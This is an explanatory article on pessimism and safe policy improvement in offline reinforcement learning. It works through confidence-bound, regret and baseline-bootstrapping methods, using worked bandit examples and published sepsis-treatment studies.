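# Pessimism under distribution shift as a design principle for safe policy improvement

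## What is safe policy improvement, and how does distribution shift threaten it?

Safe policy improvement is the task of using only past records to replace a decision rule already in use with a better one, with only a small chance that the new rule does worse. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose rewards may come late. The records mostly show what happened under the old rule, but a new rule can improve on it only by acting differently. Distribution shift is any such gap between the situations in the data and those met in use. One family of approaches, called pessimism, ranks each candidate rule by the lowest value that the evidence, or some chosen set of possibilities, allows.

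### A treatment rule learned from hospital records

Patients in septic shock first receive norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. When to add a second drug, vasopressin, is unsettled, and practice varies. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin. It divides each stay into hours. For each hour, the rule takes a description of the patient, such as blood pressure, lactate, organ-failure score and current drug doses, and returns either "start" or "do not start".

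The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (the patient's condition), actions (start or not), transition probabilities (how the next hour's condition depends on this hour's condition and action) and rewards. Here the reward combined survival in hospital with short-term changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ function and norepinephrine dose. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return is the total reward it collects, on average over chance:

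J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Kalimouttou and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 hours away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

The behaviour policy is the pattern in the clinicians' recorded decisions, though nobody wrote it down as a policy. The baseline policy is the one now in use, and the new policy must not perform worse than it. In this case the behaviour and baseline policies are the same, but they would differ if the hospitals had changed their protocol since the records were made, or if another hospital with its own practices adopted the California rule.

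The algorithm learned offline, from a fixed dataset, and could not try treatments on patients. In three outside databases with 10,217 patients, the resulting rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. The rule therefore recommends a drug that more than half of these patients never got, and how well it would work for them has to be estimated from similar patients who did get it. Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which averages the recorded returns but gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the rule. In 628 held-out patients from the same California hospitals, the rule scored 15 reward points higher than the clinicians, with a 95% interval from −48 to 129. Across all the validation data, the advantage was 31 points, with an interval from 15 to 52. The researchers did not try the rule on new patients.

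### Why maximising an estimate leads to overestimation

In an invented example, a hospital has 909 patient records. Treatment A accounts for 900 of them and has a true survival rate of 60%. Treatment B accounts for the other nine and has a true survival rate of 55%. The estimate for A will be close to 60%, but the estimate for B could be far from 55% because it rests on so few patients. There is about a 36% chance that six or more of the nine survive, which puts B's estimate at 67% or higher. A learner that picks the treatment with the highest estimate would then pick the worse one and overrate it by about 12 percentage points or more. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes the same failure in general terms: when some options have very few samples, choosing by the point estimate can select a poor option because of a lucky fluctuation, even though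 the data contain ample evidence for a good one.

Each estimate in this example is unbiased, but picking the largest introduces bias, because the expected value of the largest estimate is at least as large as the largest expected value. The bias grows as more options are compared. If the hospital had ten treatments like B, each with nine records and a true rate of 55%, the chance that at least one of them looks better than A would rise from 36% to about 99%. Similarly, a learner that searches a richer class of policies, or searches the same class more thoroughly, is more likely to find a policy that looks good only by chance.

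Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, fitted a decision tree with only two levels of splits to assign each of 2,415 patients to one of three drug strategies. On the data used to choose the tree, its estimated mortality was 27.9%, against 47.3% for the clinicians. When they fitted the tree on part of the data and evaluated it on the rest, the estimate was 37.9%. About half of the apparent gain was an artefact of choosing and evaluating the tree on the same data, even though the tree was simple and made only one decision per patient.

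When a policy makes many decisions in a row, the error can also spread. Most value-based methods estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, with a Bellman backup, which adds the immediate reward to γ times the highest estimated action value in the next state. If that estimate is too high, the error enters the value of every state that leads there, and later backups carry it further. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) gives this as the standard account of why actions with little data are dangerous: their values rest on extrapolation, and backups propagate the error. An online learner would soon try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't, so further training on the same data can make its estimates worse.

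### Two kinds of distribution shift

The mismatch described so far comes from the new policy itself. Because it acts differently, it visits state-action pairs that the behaviour policy rarely or never visited. Its actions also change which states come later. For example, a patient who receives vasopressin in hour two may be in a condition by hour ten that is rare in the records. This happens even if patients and hospitals stay the same. More records of the same kind will help, provided that the clinicians sometimes took the actions the new policy would take.

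The environment's transition probabilities can also differ from those that generated the data, because the patients are different, a pathogen has evolved, or a simulator was never quite right. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) treats this problem separately from offline learning, as distributional robustness. The separation is justified because a policy can fail even when the old data cover it perfectly, and collecting more of that data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong transition probabilities.

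In practice, both shifts tend to occur together. The median norepinephrine dose at the onset of shock was 0.05 µg/kg/min among the California patients from whom Kalimouttou and colleagues learned their rule, and 0.26 in a database covering 208 hospitals across the United States. Zhang and colleagues estimated that adding epinephrine lowered mortality by 9.7 percentage points in one hospital's records; in the multi-hospital database, the estimate was an increase of 0.7 points. The interval for the second estimate runs from −26 to +28, so chance could explain the reversal. We can't tell from these data whether the drug's effect differed between the settings or the sample was too small, which makes it hard to choose a safeguard.

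### Measuring coverage

Theorists measure the shift that a policy causes by the concentrability coefficient. Write d^π(s, a) for the frequency with which policy π visits state s and takes action a there (with later visits discounted), and d^D(s, a) for the frequency of the same pair in the data. Then

C(π) = the maximum over all (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a).

In the example above there is one state and two actions, with data frequencies 900/909 and 9/909. The policy "always A" has C = 909/900, or 1.01, and "always B" has C = 909/9, or 101. Tossing a coin between them gives 50.5, the behaviour policy itself gives 1, and choosing a treatment that no patient ever received would give infinity. Dividing the number of records by the coefficient shows roughly how many bear on the policy's least-covered choice, which for "always B" is 909/101, or nine. In Jiang and Xie's error bounds, the uncertainty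 about a policy's return grows with the square root of C/n, where n is the dataset size, so a policy with a hundred times the coefficient needs a hundred times the data for the same precision. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coefficient is infinite.

Real ratios can be much milder. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* describes a learned rule that follows the clinicians outright in 36 of 60 patient states. In one of the two states where it goes against the majority, it always gives the drug where clinicians gave it 34% of the time. The ratio of action probabilities there is about 2.9. (The full coefficient also depends on how often the new rule leads patients into that state.)

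The coefficient compares visits to states and actions rather than whole histories, which makes a great difference over long horizons. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state, where the data come from choosing between two actions at random. For a policy that always takes the same action, C is 2, however long the sequence. But a whole sequence of 20 such actions is 2²⁰ times more probable under the new policy than under the old, a factor of just over a million. Importance sampling reweights whole histories, so its weights can be that large. The vasopressin records run to as many as 120 hourly decisions per patient, which is probably part of why the interval from the California hospitals is so wide.

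A coverage condition can bound the coefficient for every policy under consideration or only for one policy of interest. Covering every policy is demanding. In Go, for example, almost every position is reachable under some policy, so the data would have to cover nearly the whole game (Che, 2025, *A Tutorial*). Pessimistic methods need coverage of only the single policy they are meant to match.

### What the guarantee promises

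A learned policy π′ is a safe improvement on the baseline π_b if

Pr[ J(π′) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the random draw of the dataset, and both returns are in the true environment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) use this definition, apart from differences in notation. Interpreting any such guarantee requires knowing what it uses for each part of the definition.

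The comparator is the policy that the new one must match. It is often the behaviour policy, a modest target because the data cover that policy by construction. Much of offline learning theory instead compares the new policy with the best possible one, for which the data may hold little evidence. The usual algorithms assume the behaviour policy is known, as *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) points out, but a hospital has to estimate it from the same records.

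The number δ is the permitted chance of failure. If many hospitals ran the same procedure on their own data with δ = 0.05, one should expect no more than one in twenty to end up with a policy that breaks the promise. The slack ζ is how far below the baseline a policy may fall without breaking it. Engelen and colleagues observe that the theory requires so much data that practitioners commonly fix by hand how many records count as enough, then calculate the resulting ζ. That ζ can be too large to mean anything. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return exceeds 100, so every policy is "safe" with a slack of 100. The vasopressin results translate roughly into these terms. On the California patients, the lower end of the interval was −48, which supports a claim of safe improvement at δ = 0.025 only with a slack of 48 reward points. On the pooled validation data, the lower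 end was above zero, so the rule passes with no slack.

It passes if the assumptions hold. The recorded state must contain everything that affects both the choice of action and what follows, and the environment must behave the same way once the policy is in use. The hospital records lacked the source of the infection, which the treating clinicians may well have known. The reward must also measure what people want. Kalimouttou and colleagues chose the weights of its components themselves, and the results were no longer statistically significant when they weighted every component equally.

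"Safe" in this literature therefore means only "no worse on average than the baseline". If a baseline saves 60% of mild cases and 60% of severe ones, and the groups are equally large, a new policy that saves 75% and 50% counts as a safe improvement with zero slack, although it is worse for half of the patients. The definition also does not depend on how good the baseline was. Galesloot and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the baseline is safe and does not bound the actual safety of the result.

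### Three forms of pessimism

Conservative offline reinforcement learning assumes the worst case among the values consistent with the data. In the simplest version, the learner computes a lower confidence bound for each option, a number that the true value exceeds with high probability, and picks the option with the highest bound. For treatment A, with 900 records and 60% survival, a standard 95% interval (from Hoeffding's inequality) has a half-width of 4.5 points, so the bound is 55.5%. For treatment B, the half-width is 45 points, so the learner stays with A even if all nine patients given B survived, because B's bound would be only 54.7%. In an MDP, as Chi and colleagues explain, the learner applies a penalty to the value of each state-action pair, which shrinks as the number of records for that pair grows. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement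 learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies conservative Q-learning, which holds down the estimated values of actions that are poorly represented in the data, to steroid dosing.

A KL penalty keeps the new policy close to a reference policy without explicitly computing a worst case. The learner maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the reference's, taken under the new policy. This penalty is common for language models, which are policies over responses to prompts. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, and the reward is often a learned proxy for what people want. With the clinicians' mix of treatments as the reference, the divergence is 0.01 nats for "always A" and ln 101, or 4.6 nats, for "always B". Unlike the width of a confidence bound, this divergence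 does not shrink as evidence accumulates. With a hundred times as many records in the same proportions, the hospital would know B's survival rate to within a few points, but the divergence for "always B" would still be 4.6 nats.

Distributionally robust optimization looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst model in an ambiguity set. The designer specifies this set, for instance as all transition probabilities within some distance of the estimated ones. If the radius at each state-action pair reflects the number of records there, the set covers sampling error and works much like a confidence bound. If the designer instead picks one radius for all pairs, to allow for changes in the environment, pairs with few records get no extra penalty. For example, with a radius of 10 percentage points on survival, A falls from 60% to 50% and B, whose estimate is high by luck, falls from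 67% to 57%, so B still ranks higher.

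## Why choose the policy with the best worst case?

The argument for pessimism is easiest to follow in a bandit, which is an MDP with a single state and a single decision. A policy then comes down to a choice among actions, called arms. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the records cover three arms. Around the average reward of each arm, the learner puts an interval of half-width

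b = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the arm's number of records, K = 3 is the number of arms and δ = 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, each interval has at most a δ/K chance of missing the arm's true mean, so the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%.

| Arm | Records | Average reward | Half-width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
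| B | 4 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| C | 200 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

No reward exceeds 1, so B's interval stops there. A greedy learner picks B, which has the higher average. A pessimistic learner picks A, which has the highest lower bound. If A's true mean is 0.60 and B's is 0.40, pessimism gains 0.20 on every later decision. If B's true mean is instead 0.95, pessimism gives up 0.35 on each. Four records are too few to tell which case holds, because even with a true mean of 0.40, Hoeffding's inequality allows up to a 20% chance of an average of 0.85 or more. Pessimism could give up more than it could gain, so the example alone gives no reason to prefer A. Pessimism does, however, offer a guarantee about how large the loss can be.

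### The loss is at most the underestimate

Write r(a) for the true mean of arm a, L(a) for its lower bound and â for the arm with the highest lower bound. Let a be any arm with which we want to compare the learner's choice. The difference between them splits into three parts:

r(a) − r(â) = [r(a) − L(a)] + [L(a) − L(â)] + [L(â) − r(â)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because â has the highest lower bound. The last bracket is also zero or negative, provided that L(â) really lies below the true mean. Dropping both leaves

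r(a) − r(â) ≤ r(a) − L(a) ≤ 2b(a).

The learner therefore loses to any comparator by at most the amount it underestimated that comparator. With the record counts in the table, it can lose by at most 0.10 to A and 0.22 to C, whatever the observed averages are. The bound for B is 1.55, which is useless when no reward exceeds 1.

The derivation also holds for more than three options. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (2022) gives the same three-part split for an arbitrary class of policies. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a version for many-step problems, in which the penalties add up along the comparator's path. The inequality seems to be older than these papers. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe it as folklore that they could not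 trace to a source.

The first of the argument's two premises is that the lower bounds are valid for all arms at once, since any arm might have the highest bound. Suppose the learner wrongly gave B a half-width of 0.20, which would be right for about 60 records. B's lower bound would be 0.65, and the learner would pick it. If B's true mean were 0.40, the last bracket would be +0.25 instead of negative. The same thing can happen if the records are not independent or the environment has changed since they were collected.

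The other premise is that the data cover the comparator. A lower bound of −100 for B would be valid, and it would weaken the guarantee against B but not the one against A. So every bound must be valid, but only the comparator's has to be tight. The comparator need not be the best arm, either. If B's true mean is 0.95, A falls short of B by 0.35 and the learner falls short of A by at most 0.10, so the learner falls short of B by at most 0.45. If the comparator is the baseline policy, the inequality already guarantees safe improvement, with a slack of 2b.

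However, a valid bound is not enough to change a decision. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) point out in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that subtracting the same large constant from every estimate would make all the bounds valid. The ranking would not change, just as it doesn't with a single radius for all options. A penalty that is larger for options with less evidence can change the ranking, even if it is smaller than the full half-width. In the three-arm example, 35% of the half-width is enough to put A ahead of B.

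### From covering every policy to covering one

For a greedy learner, the same split gives a different result. Let r̂ be the average reward and g the arm with the highest average. Then

r(a) − r(g) ≤ [r(a) − r̂(a)] + [r̂(g) − r(g)].

The second bracket is the overestimate of the chosen arm, and it can be positive. Because the greedy learner might choose any arm, a guarantee must allow for the widest interval among them. Against A, the bound is 0.05 + 0.77 = 0.82, compared with 0.10 for the pessimistic learner.

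Buckman and colleagues prove a general form of this result for maximising an estimate in place of the true objective. Their bound is also a sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option is not underrated by much. The second is the largest overestimate of any option. An overestimate can therefore do much more damage than an underestimate of the same size, because overrating a single mediocre option can cause it to be chosen, while underrating a hundred of them is harmless.

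The greedy learner's extra term comes from the bias of picking the largest estimate. Jin and colleagues call it "spurious correlation", because the choice of arm and the error in its estimate depend on the same data. They call the remaining term "intrinsic uncertainty". It concerns only the comparator, which does not depend on the data, so it is free of this selection bias. No algorithm can remove this second term, because it reflects how little information the data contain about the comparator.

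With 1,204 records in the example, the concentrability coefficient is 1.2 for "always A", 6 for "always C" and 301 for "always B". An arm's half-width is proportional to the square root of its coefficient. The greedy learner's guarantee depends on the largest coefficient, 301, even when the comparison is with A, so it requires what theorists call all-policy coverage. The pessimistic learner's guarantee depends on the comparator's coefficient, which is 1.2 for A, so it requires single-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie give two bounds for many-step problems that differ only in the coefficient they contain, which is the maximum over all policies in one and the comparator's in the other.

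In many-step problems, this can determine whether the requirement is feasible. Jiang and Xie describe a decision tree in which every path from root to leaf is a separate policy. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and however someone collects the data, at least one path has a coefficient of a million or more. If the data come from a demonstrator who always follows one good path, that path has a coefficient of 1. A pessimistic learner can then match the demonstrator without any data on the other paths.

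Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, quantify this guarantee. Their bandit algorithm uses the same half-width as the example above. Its expected loss against the best arm is of order √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor, where C is the best arm's coefficient and N is the number of records. They also show that greedy choice can fail even with excellent data. For any N of at least 500, there is a bandit in which the best arm accounts for at least 91% of the records, yet the greedy learner's expected loss is nearly 0.3. In their example, the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while its rivals give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If a rival has only one record and that record is a 1, it looks twice as good as the best arm.

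When C is at least 2, no algorithm can improve on the order √(C/N) across all such problems. When C is below 2, the best arm accounts for more than half the records, and it is better to ignore the rewards and simply pick the most common arm. If the best arm has an 80% share of 100 records, the expected loss is at most about two in ten billion. But this method fails completely when the best arm has less than half the records, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the pessimistic penalty gives the best possible rate for both ranges of C. In the three-arm example, A has 83% of the records, so picking the most common arm would also have led to A.

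The result is more favourable to pessimism when there are at least two states (S ≥ 2) and the learner still makes only one decision. The expected loss is then of order √(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N, which Rashidinejad and colleagues show is the best possible for every value of C, up to logarithmic factors. The S/N term accounts for states in which the best action never appears in the data.

### An objection: greedy and optimistic learners have the same worst case

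A guarantee is a reason to choose pessimism only if the alternatives lack one. Xiao and colleagues show that, by one standard measure, the alternatives do about as well. They study rules that rank each arm by its average reward plus α/√n, where n is the arm's number of records. A negative α gives a pessimistic learner, zero a greedy one, and a positive α an optimistic one, which prefers arms with few records. They hold the number of records for each arm fixed and measure a rule by its largest expected loss over all possible reward distributions. No rule can have a worst-case loss of smaller order than 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest number of records for any arm. Every rule with α in a certain range achieves this order up to a logarithmic factor, which makes it nearly minimax optimal.

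In the three-arm example, the worst case for a pessimistic learner is that B is excellent, and the worst case for a greedy or optimistic learner is that B is terrible. Four records can't rule out either case, and the two mistakes are similar in size.

The result does not contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, because the two groups take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best arm has a coefficient of at most C. Xiao and colleagues allow any problem with the given record counts, including those in which the least-recorded arm is the best. They therefore disagree about whether it is reasonable to assume that the data cover a good policy.

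Whether pessimism does better depends on which arms have many records. Xiao and colleagues derive separate bounds for individual problems. A pessimistic learner does well whenever at least one good arm has many records. To do well, an optimistic learner needs many records for every arm worse than some good arm, so that none of those worse arms looks attractive through lack of evidence. The greedy learner's bound is small only when both conditions hold. If only bad arms have many records, an optimistic learner correctly moves to one of the others, while a pessimistic learner stays with a bad one.

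If the m arms with plentiful records are chosen at random from k arms, pessimism has a better upper bound on its loss than optimism with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This probability is at least 50% when one of two arms is well recorded, and at least 99.6% when five of ten are. Because these results compare only upper bounds, Xiao and colleagues also simulated the actual losses. With 100 arms, pessimism did best when the data came mostly from the best or the tenth-best arm, and optimism did best when the top arm or the top ten had very few records. The share of randomly generated problems on which pessimism beat both alternatives approached 100% as the number of arms grew.

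Random selection is probably a harsh test for pessimism. Competent doctors use good treatments more often than bad ones, so their records are likely to cover at least one good policy. This argument is weaker when the baseline is poor or everyone has followed the same mistaken convention.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for a criterion that would favour one rule without any assumption about coverage. They proved that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. They then divided the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value. By this measure, pessimism is nearly optimal, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. But the measure discounts large losses when the best arm has few records, which is where pessimism incurs them. The result therefore describes when pessimism does well more than it justifies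 giving those cases priority. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) concludes that pessimism may have no special role in offline optimisation, but leaves the question open.

Buckman and colleagues gave an empirical reason to think that the problems that favour pessimism are the common ones. In most real tasks, they argue, there are many bad policies and few good ones, and the data leave most policies highly uncertain. A greedy learner will overrate some of the uncertain policies, and because most policies are bad, the one it picks is likely to be bad too. Their example is a bandit with 1,000 arms. The first has a mean of 0.99 and 10,000 records, and each of the others has a mean of 0.01 and a single record. The chance that at least one of the 999 bad arms shows a perfect score is about 99.996%, so the greedy learner almost always picks a bad arm. A many-step problem can easily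 have far more policies than the data have records, so the imbalance is less contrived there than it looks in a bandit.

Their experiments, from 2020, mostly followed the theory. In a small grid world with 2,000 recorded transitions, they varied the policy that collected the data from random to optimal. The greedy method did well with varied data and badly when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy. Imitation did well only if the policy it copied was good. A method that penalised each action according to its uncertainty did best overall. They then trained neural networks on four simplified Atari games. Because they couldn't reliably compute the networks' uncertainty, they used a cruder penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. This pessimistic method matched near-optimal data-collecting policies and improved somewhat on more random ones. On Freeway, however, it barely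 improved on imitation when the data were moderately random, while the greedy method was nearly optimal. The results for the games are suggestive at most, because there were only three runs per setting.

### The worst case of what?

So far, "worst case" has meant the lowest return. Another option is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy in the same environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a policy's maximum regret as its largest regret over a class of possible MDPs, and calls the policy that minimises it minimax optimal. When the environment is known, maximising return and minimising regret are equivalent, because the best policy's return is a constant. But the best possible return differs between environments, so the two criteria can lead to different policies when the environment is unknown.

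Suppose that B has ten records instead of four, with the same average of 0.85. Its half-width falls to 0.49 and its interval now runs from 0.36 to 1. The lower bound for A is still higher, at 0.55, so maximising the worst-case return selects A. For regret, consider what could go wrong with each choice:

- With A, the worst case is that A is worth 0.55 and B is worth 1, a regret of 0.45.
- With B, the worst case is that B is worth 0.36 and A is worth 0.65, a regret of 0.29.

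Minimising the worst-case regret therefore selects B. C has a worst-case regret of 0.61, which is higher than that of A or B. Randomising lowers the regret further. If the learner chooses B with probability 0.61 and A otherwise, its worst-case expected regret falls to 0.18, because no single environment makes both choices bad. Jiang and Xie illustrate the same effect with two arms of equal worst-case regret, where mixing the arms halves that regret.

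The better criterion depends on what counts as a failure. A hospital that must not fall below its present standard cares about the return it can guarantee. A company choosing between advertisements may care more about missed opportunities. Because regret, unlike return, counts missed opportunities as losses, minimising it leaves more room for uncertain actions that could bring gains.

Even for worst-case return, the order of the steps matters. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) distinguishes two procedures that earlier work had both called pessimism. One finds the policy whose lowest return across the plausible environments is highest. The other first finds the environment in which the best achievable return is lowest, then chooses the best policy for that environment. Only the first procedure guarantees the best worst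 case. Suppose action x returns 0.50 in one environment and 1 in another, while action y returns 0.52 in the first and 0 in the second. The best achievable return is lowest in the first environment, so the second procedure chooses y, which returns 0 if the second environment is the true one. The first procedure chooses x, which is at most 0.02 below the best achievable return in either environment.

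### Why care about the worst case at all?

The classic defence of worst-case reasoning comes from decision theory, in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 paper *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*. They showed that anyone whose preferences between uncertain options satisfy certain axioms ranks those options as though by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. Two of the axioms, as Xiao and colleagues report, are uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Uncertainty aversion means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much. Certainty-independence means that mixing both options with the same sure payoff does not change which one the person prefers.

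Preferring the option with the best worst case can seem reasonable when the odds are unknown. For example, if an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, a bet on either colour could have any chance of winning from 0 to 100%, so the worst case for each bet is zero. But if you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, your chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. Someone who prefers the coin toss to either bet values protection against not knowing the odds, and no single probability for red can explain that preference.

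The theorem does not determine the set of distributions, so it gives no reason to use a 95% confidence interval instead of a 50% one. The set may even contain only one distribution, in which case the person maximises expected utility and isn't pessimistic at all, yet still satisfies the axioms.

The Bayesian objection is that choosing by the worst case ignores how probable that case is. In the example with four records for B, if B's true mean is either 0.40 or 0.95, choosing B has the higher expected reward when the probability of 0.95 is above 36%. A pessimistic learner chooses A whether that probability is 1% or 99%. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves a more general result. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over what the true rewards might be, and updates it on the data. For any dataset, the action with the highest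 updated expected reward is by definition at least as good in expectation as any other action, including the pessimist's choice. The same holds on average over datasets, so if the true rewards are drawn from the prior, choosing the action with the highest updated mean gives the lowest average loss, and adding pessimism can't reduce it.

This does not justify the greedy learner from the start of the section, who used raw averages. Updating a prior pulls the estimates for arms with few records towards the prior mean, which already removes much of the error that pessimism is meant to prevent. Suppose the prior mean is 0.40 and has the weight of eight records. Then the estimate for B drops from 0.85 to (4 × 0.85 + 8 × 0.40)/12 = 0.55, while A stays at about 0.60, so the Bayesian learner also picks A. With a weaker prior, a mean of 0.50 with the weight of two records, the estimate for B is 0.73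 and the learner picks B.

The Bayesian guarantee depends on how accurate the prior is, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. A hospital with records on many similar drugs can estimate how good a new one is likely to be and how much weight to give that estimate. Without such records, the Bayesian learner's choice between A and B depends on an assumption that can't be tested with data from four patients.

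## How can a new policy be guaranteed to do no worse than the old one?

A hospital without a trustworthy prior can still aim for a policy that does no worse than its current one. When there is only one decision, choosing the arm with the highest lower bound achieves this to within twice the half-width of the baseline arm's confidence interval. For a sequence of decisions, the hospital needs a lower bound on the return of a whole policy, or on the difference between two policies' returns.

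### Testing a policy on old records

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, get such a bound by testing a single candidate policy on records from the old one. The user chooses a required return ρ₋ and a permitted chance of error δ. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states, actions and rewards.
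2. Use the training set to find the policy with the highest estimated return among those that seem likely to pass the test.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's return from the test set alone.
4. Deploy the policy if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise, keep the old policy.

Using one part of the data to choose a policy and another to evaluate it prevents the selection bias that comes from doing both on the same data. The permitted error δ applies to only one update. Over k updates, the total can reach kδ, as Thomas notes in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017).

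Because the test trajectories come from the old policy, the third step has to reweight them. The importance weight of a trajectory with T steps is

w = [π′(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π′(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)].

Multiplying a trajectory's return by w gives a number whose expected value is J(π′). The environment's transition probabilities cancel out of the ratio w, so this works without a model of the environment. But w is a product of one factor per step, so it can vary enormously when T is large.

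Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the new one takes the first action 90% of the time. Each step multiplies the trajectory's weight by 1.8 if the first action was taken and by 0.2 if the second was. After 20 steps, a typical trajectory with ten of each has a weight of about 0.00004. About one trajectory in a million has the first action at every step, with a weight of about 127,000. Even if every trajectory had a return of 1, the variance of the weighted returns over T steps would be 1.64^T − 1. To estimate their mean with a standard error of 0.1, the hospital would need 64 trajectories for one step, about 14,000 for ten steps and about two million for 20.

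The strictest of the lower bounds that Thomas and colleagues use comes from their companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). This bound replaces every weighted return above a cap c with c. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so weighted returns can't be negative. Capping can only lower their average, so the bound remains valid. A low cap discards much of what the heavily weighted trajectories contribute, while a high cap requires a larger margin for error. With 1,000 test trajectories and δ = 0.05, one part of that margin is 0.0086c, so a cap of 100 subtracts 0.86 from a return that can't exceed 1.

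Thomas and colleagues also try two tighter but approximate bounds. One treats the average as normally distributed, and the other estimates its distribution by resampling the data 2,000 times. In 100,000 simulated trials with a skewed distribution like that of weighted returns, the strict 95% bound never failed, and the resampling bound failed about 5% of the time, the intended rate. On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, no new policy passed under the strict bound with 50 trajectories, but some did with 900. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the old policy reduced this number to 400. With repeated updates, policies passed under the resampling bound after as few as 50 trajectories. Fewer than 0.6% of the policies that passed on Mountain Car were worse than required, well below the permitted 5%.

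In these experiments, ρ₋ was an estimate of the old policy's return. If that estimate is too low, a new policy can pass the test and still be worse than the old one. The test also accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) stress this limitation in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. For example, a hospital with plenty of evidence for a better treatment in early shock, but almost none for late shock, would want to change only the early treatment.

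### Copying the baseline where records are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) makes this choice separately for each state-action pair. Its algorithm, SPIBB, estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from the observed frequencies. It classes every pair with fewer than N records as uncertain, and the new policy must give each uncertain action the same probability as the baseline does. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N records. The algorithm then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats these steps until the policy stops changing.

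Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such step with four actions in a single state:

| Action | Estimated value | Records | Baseline probability | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Few | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Many | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Many | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | Few | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but its probability stays at 0.2 because few records support that estimate. The relaxed variant can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it, so it drops action 1.

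The theorem for the standard version says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, J(π′) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where

ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − [Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π_b)].

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is an upper limit on the size of any return, and Ĵ is the return in the estimated model. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the second subtracts the improvement the model predicts. If the predicted improvement exceeds the allowance for error, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees an actual gain.

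The model may be badly wrong about the outcomes of uncertain pairs, so the proof treats each stretch in which the policy copies the baseline as one long move. The baseline generated the data, so the data already show where these stretches lead. The model's error for any policy that satisfies the constraint is then at most half of the first term. The baseline also satisfies the constraint, so the error in comparing the two policies is at most twice that, which is the full first term.

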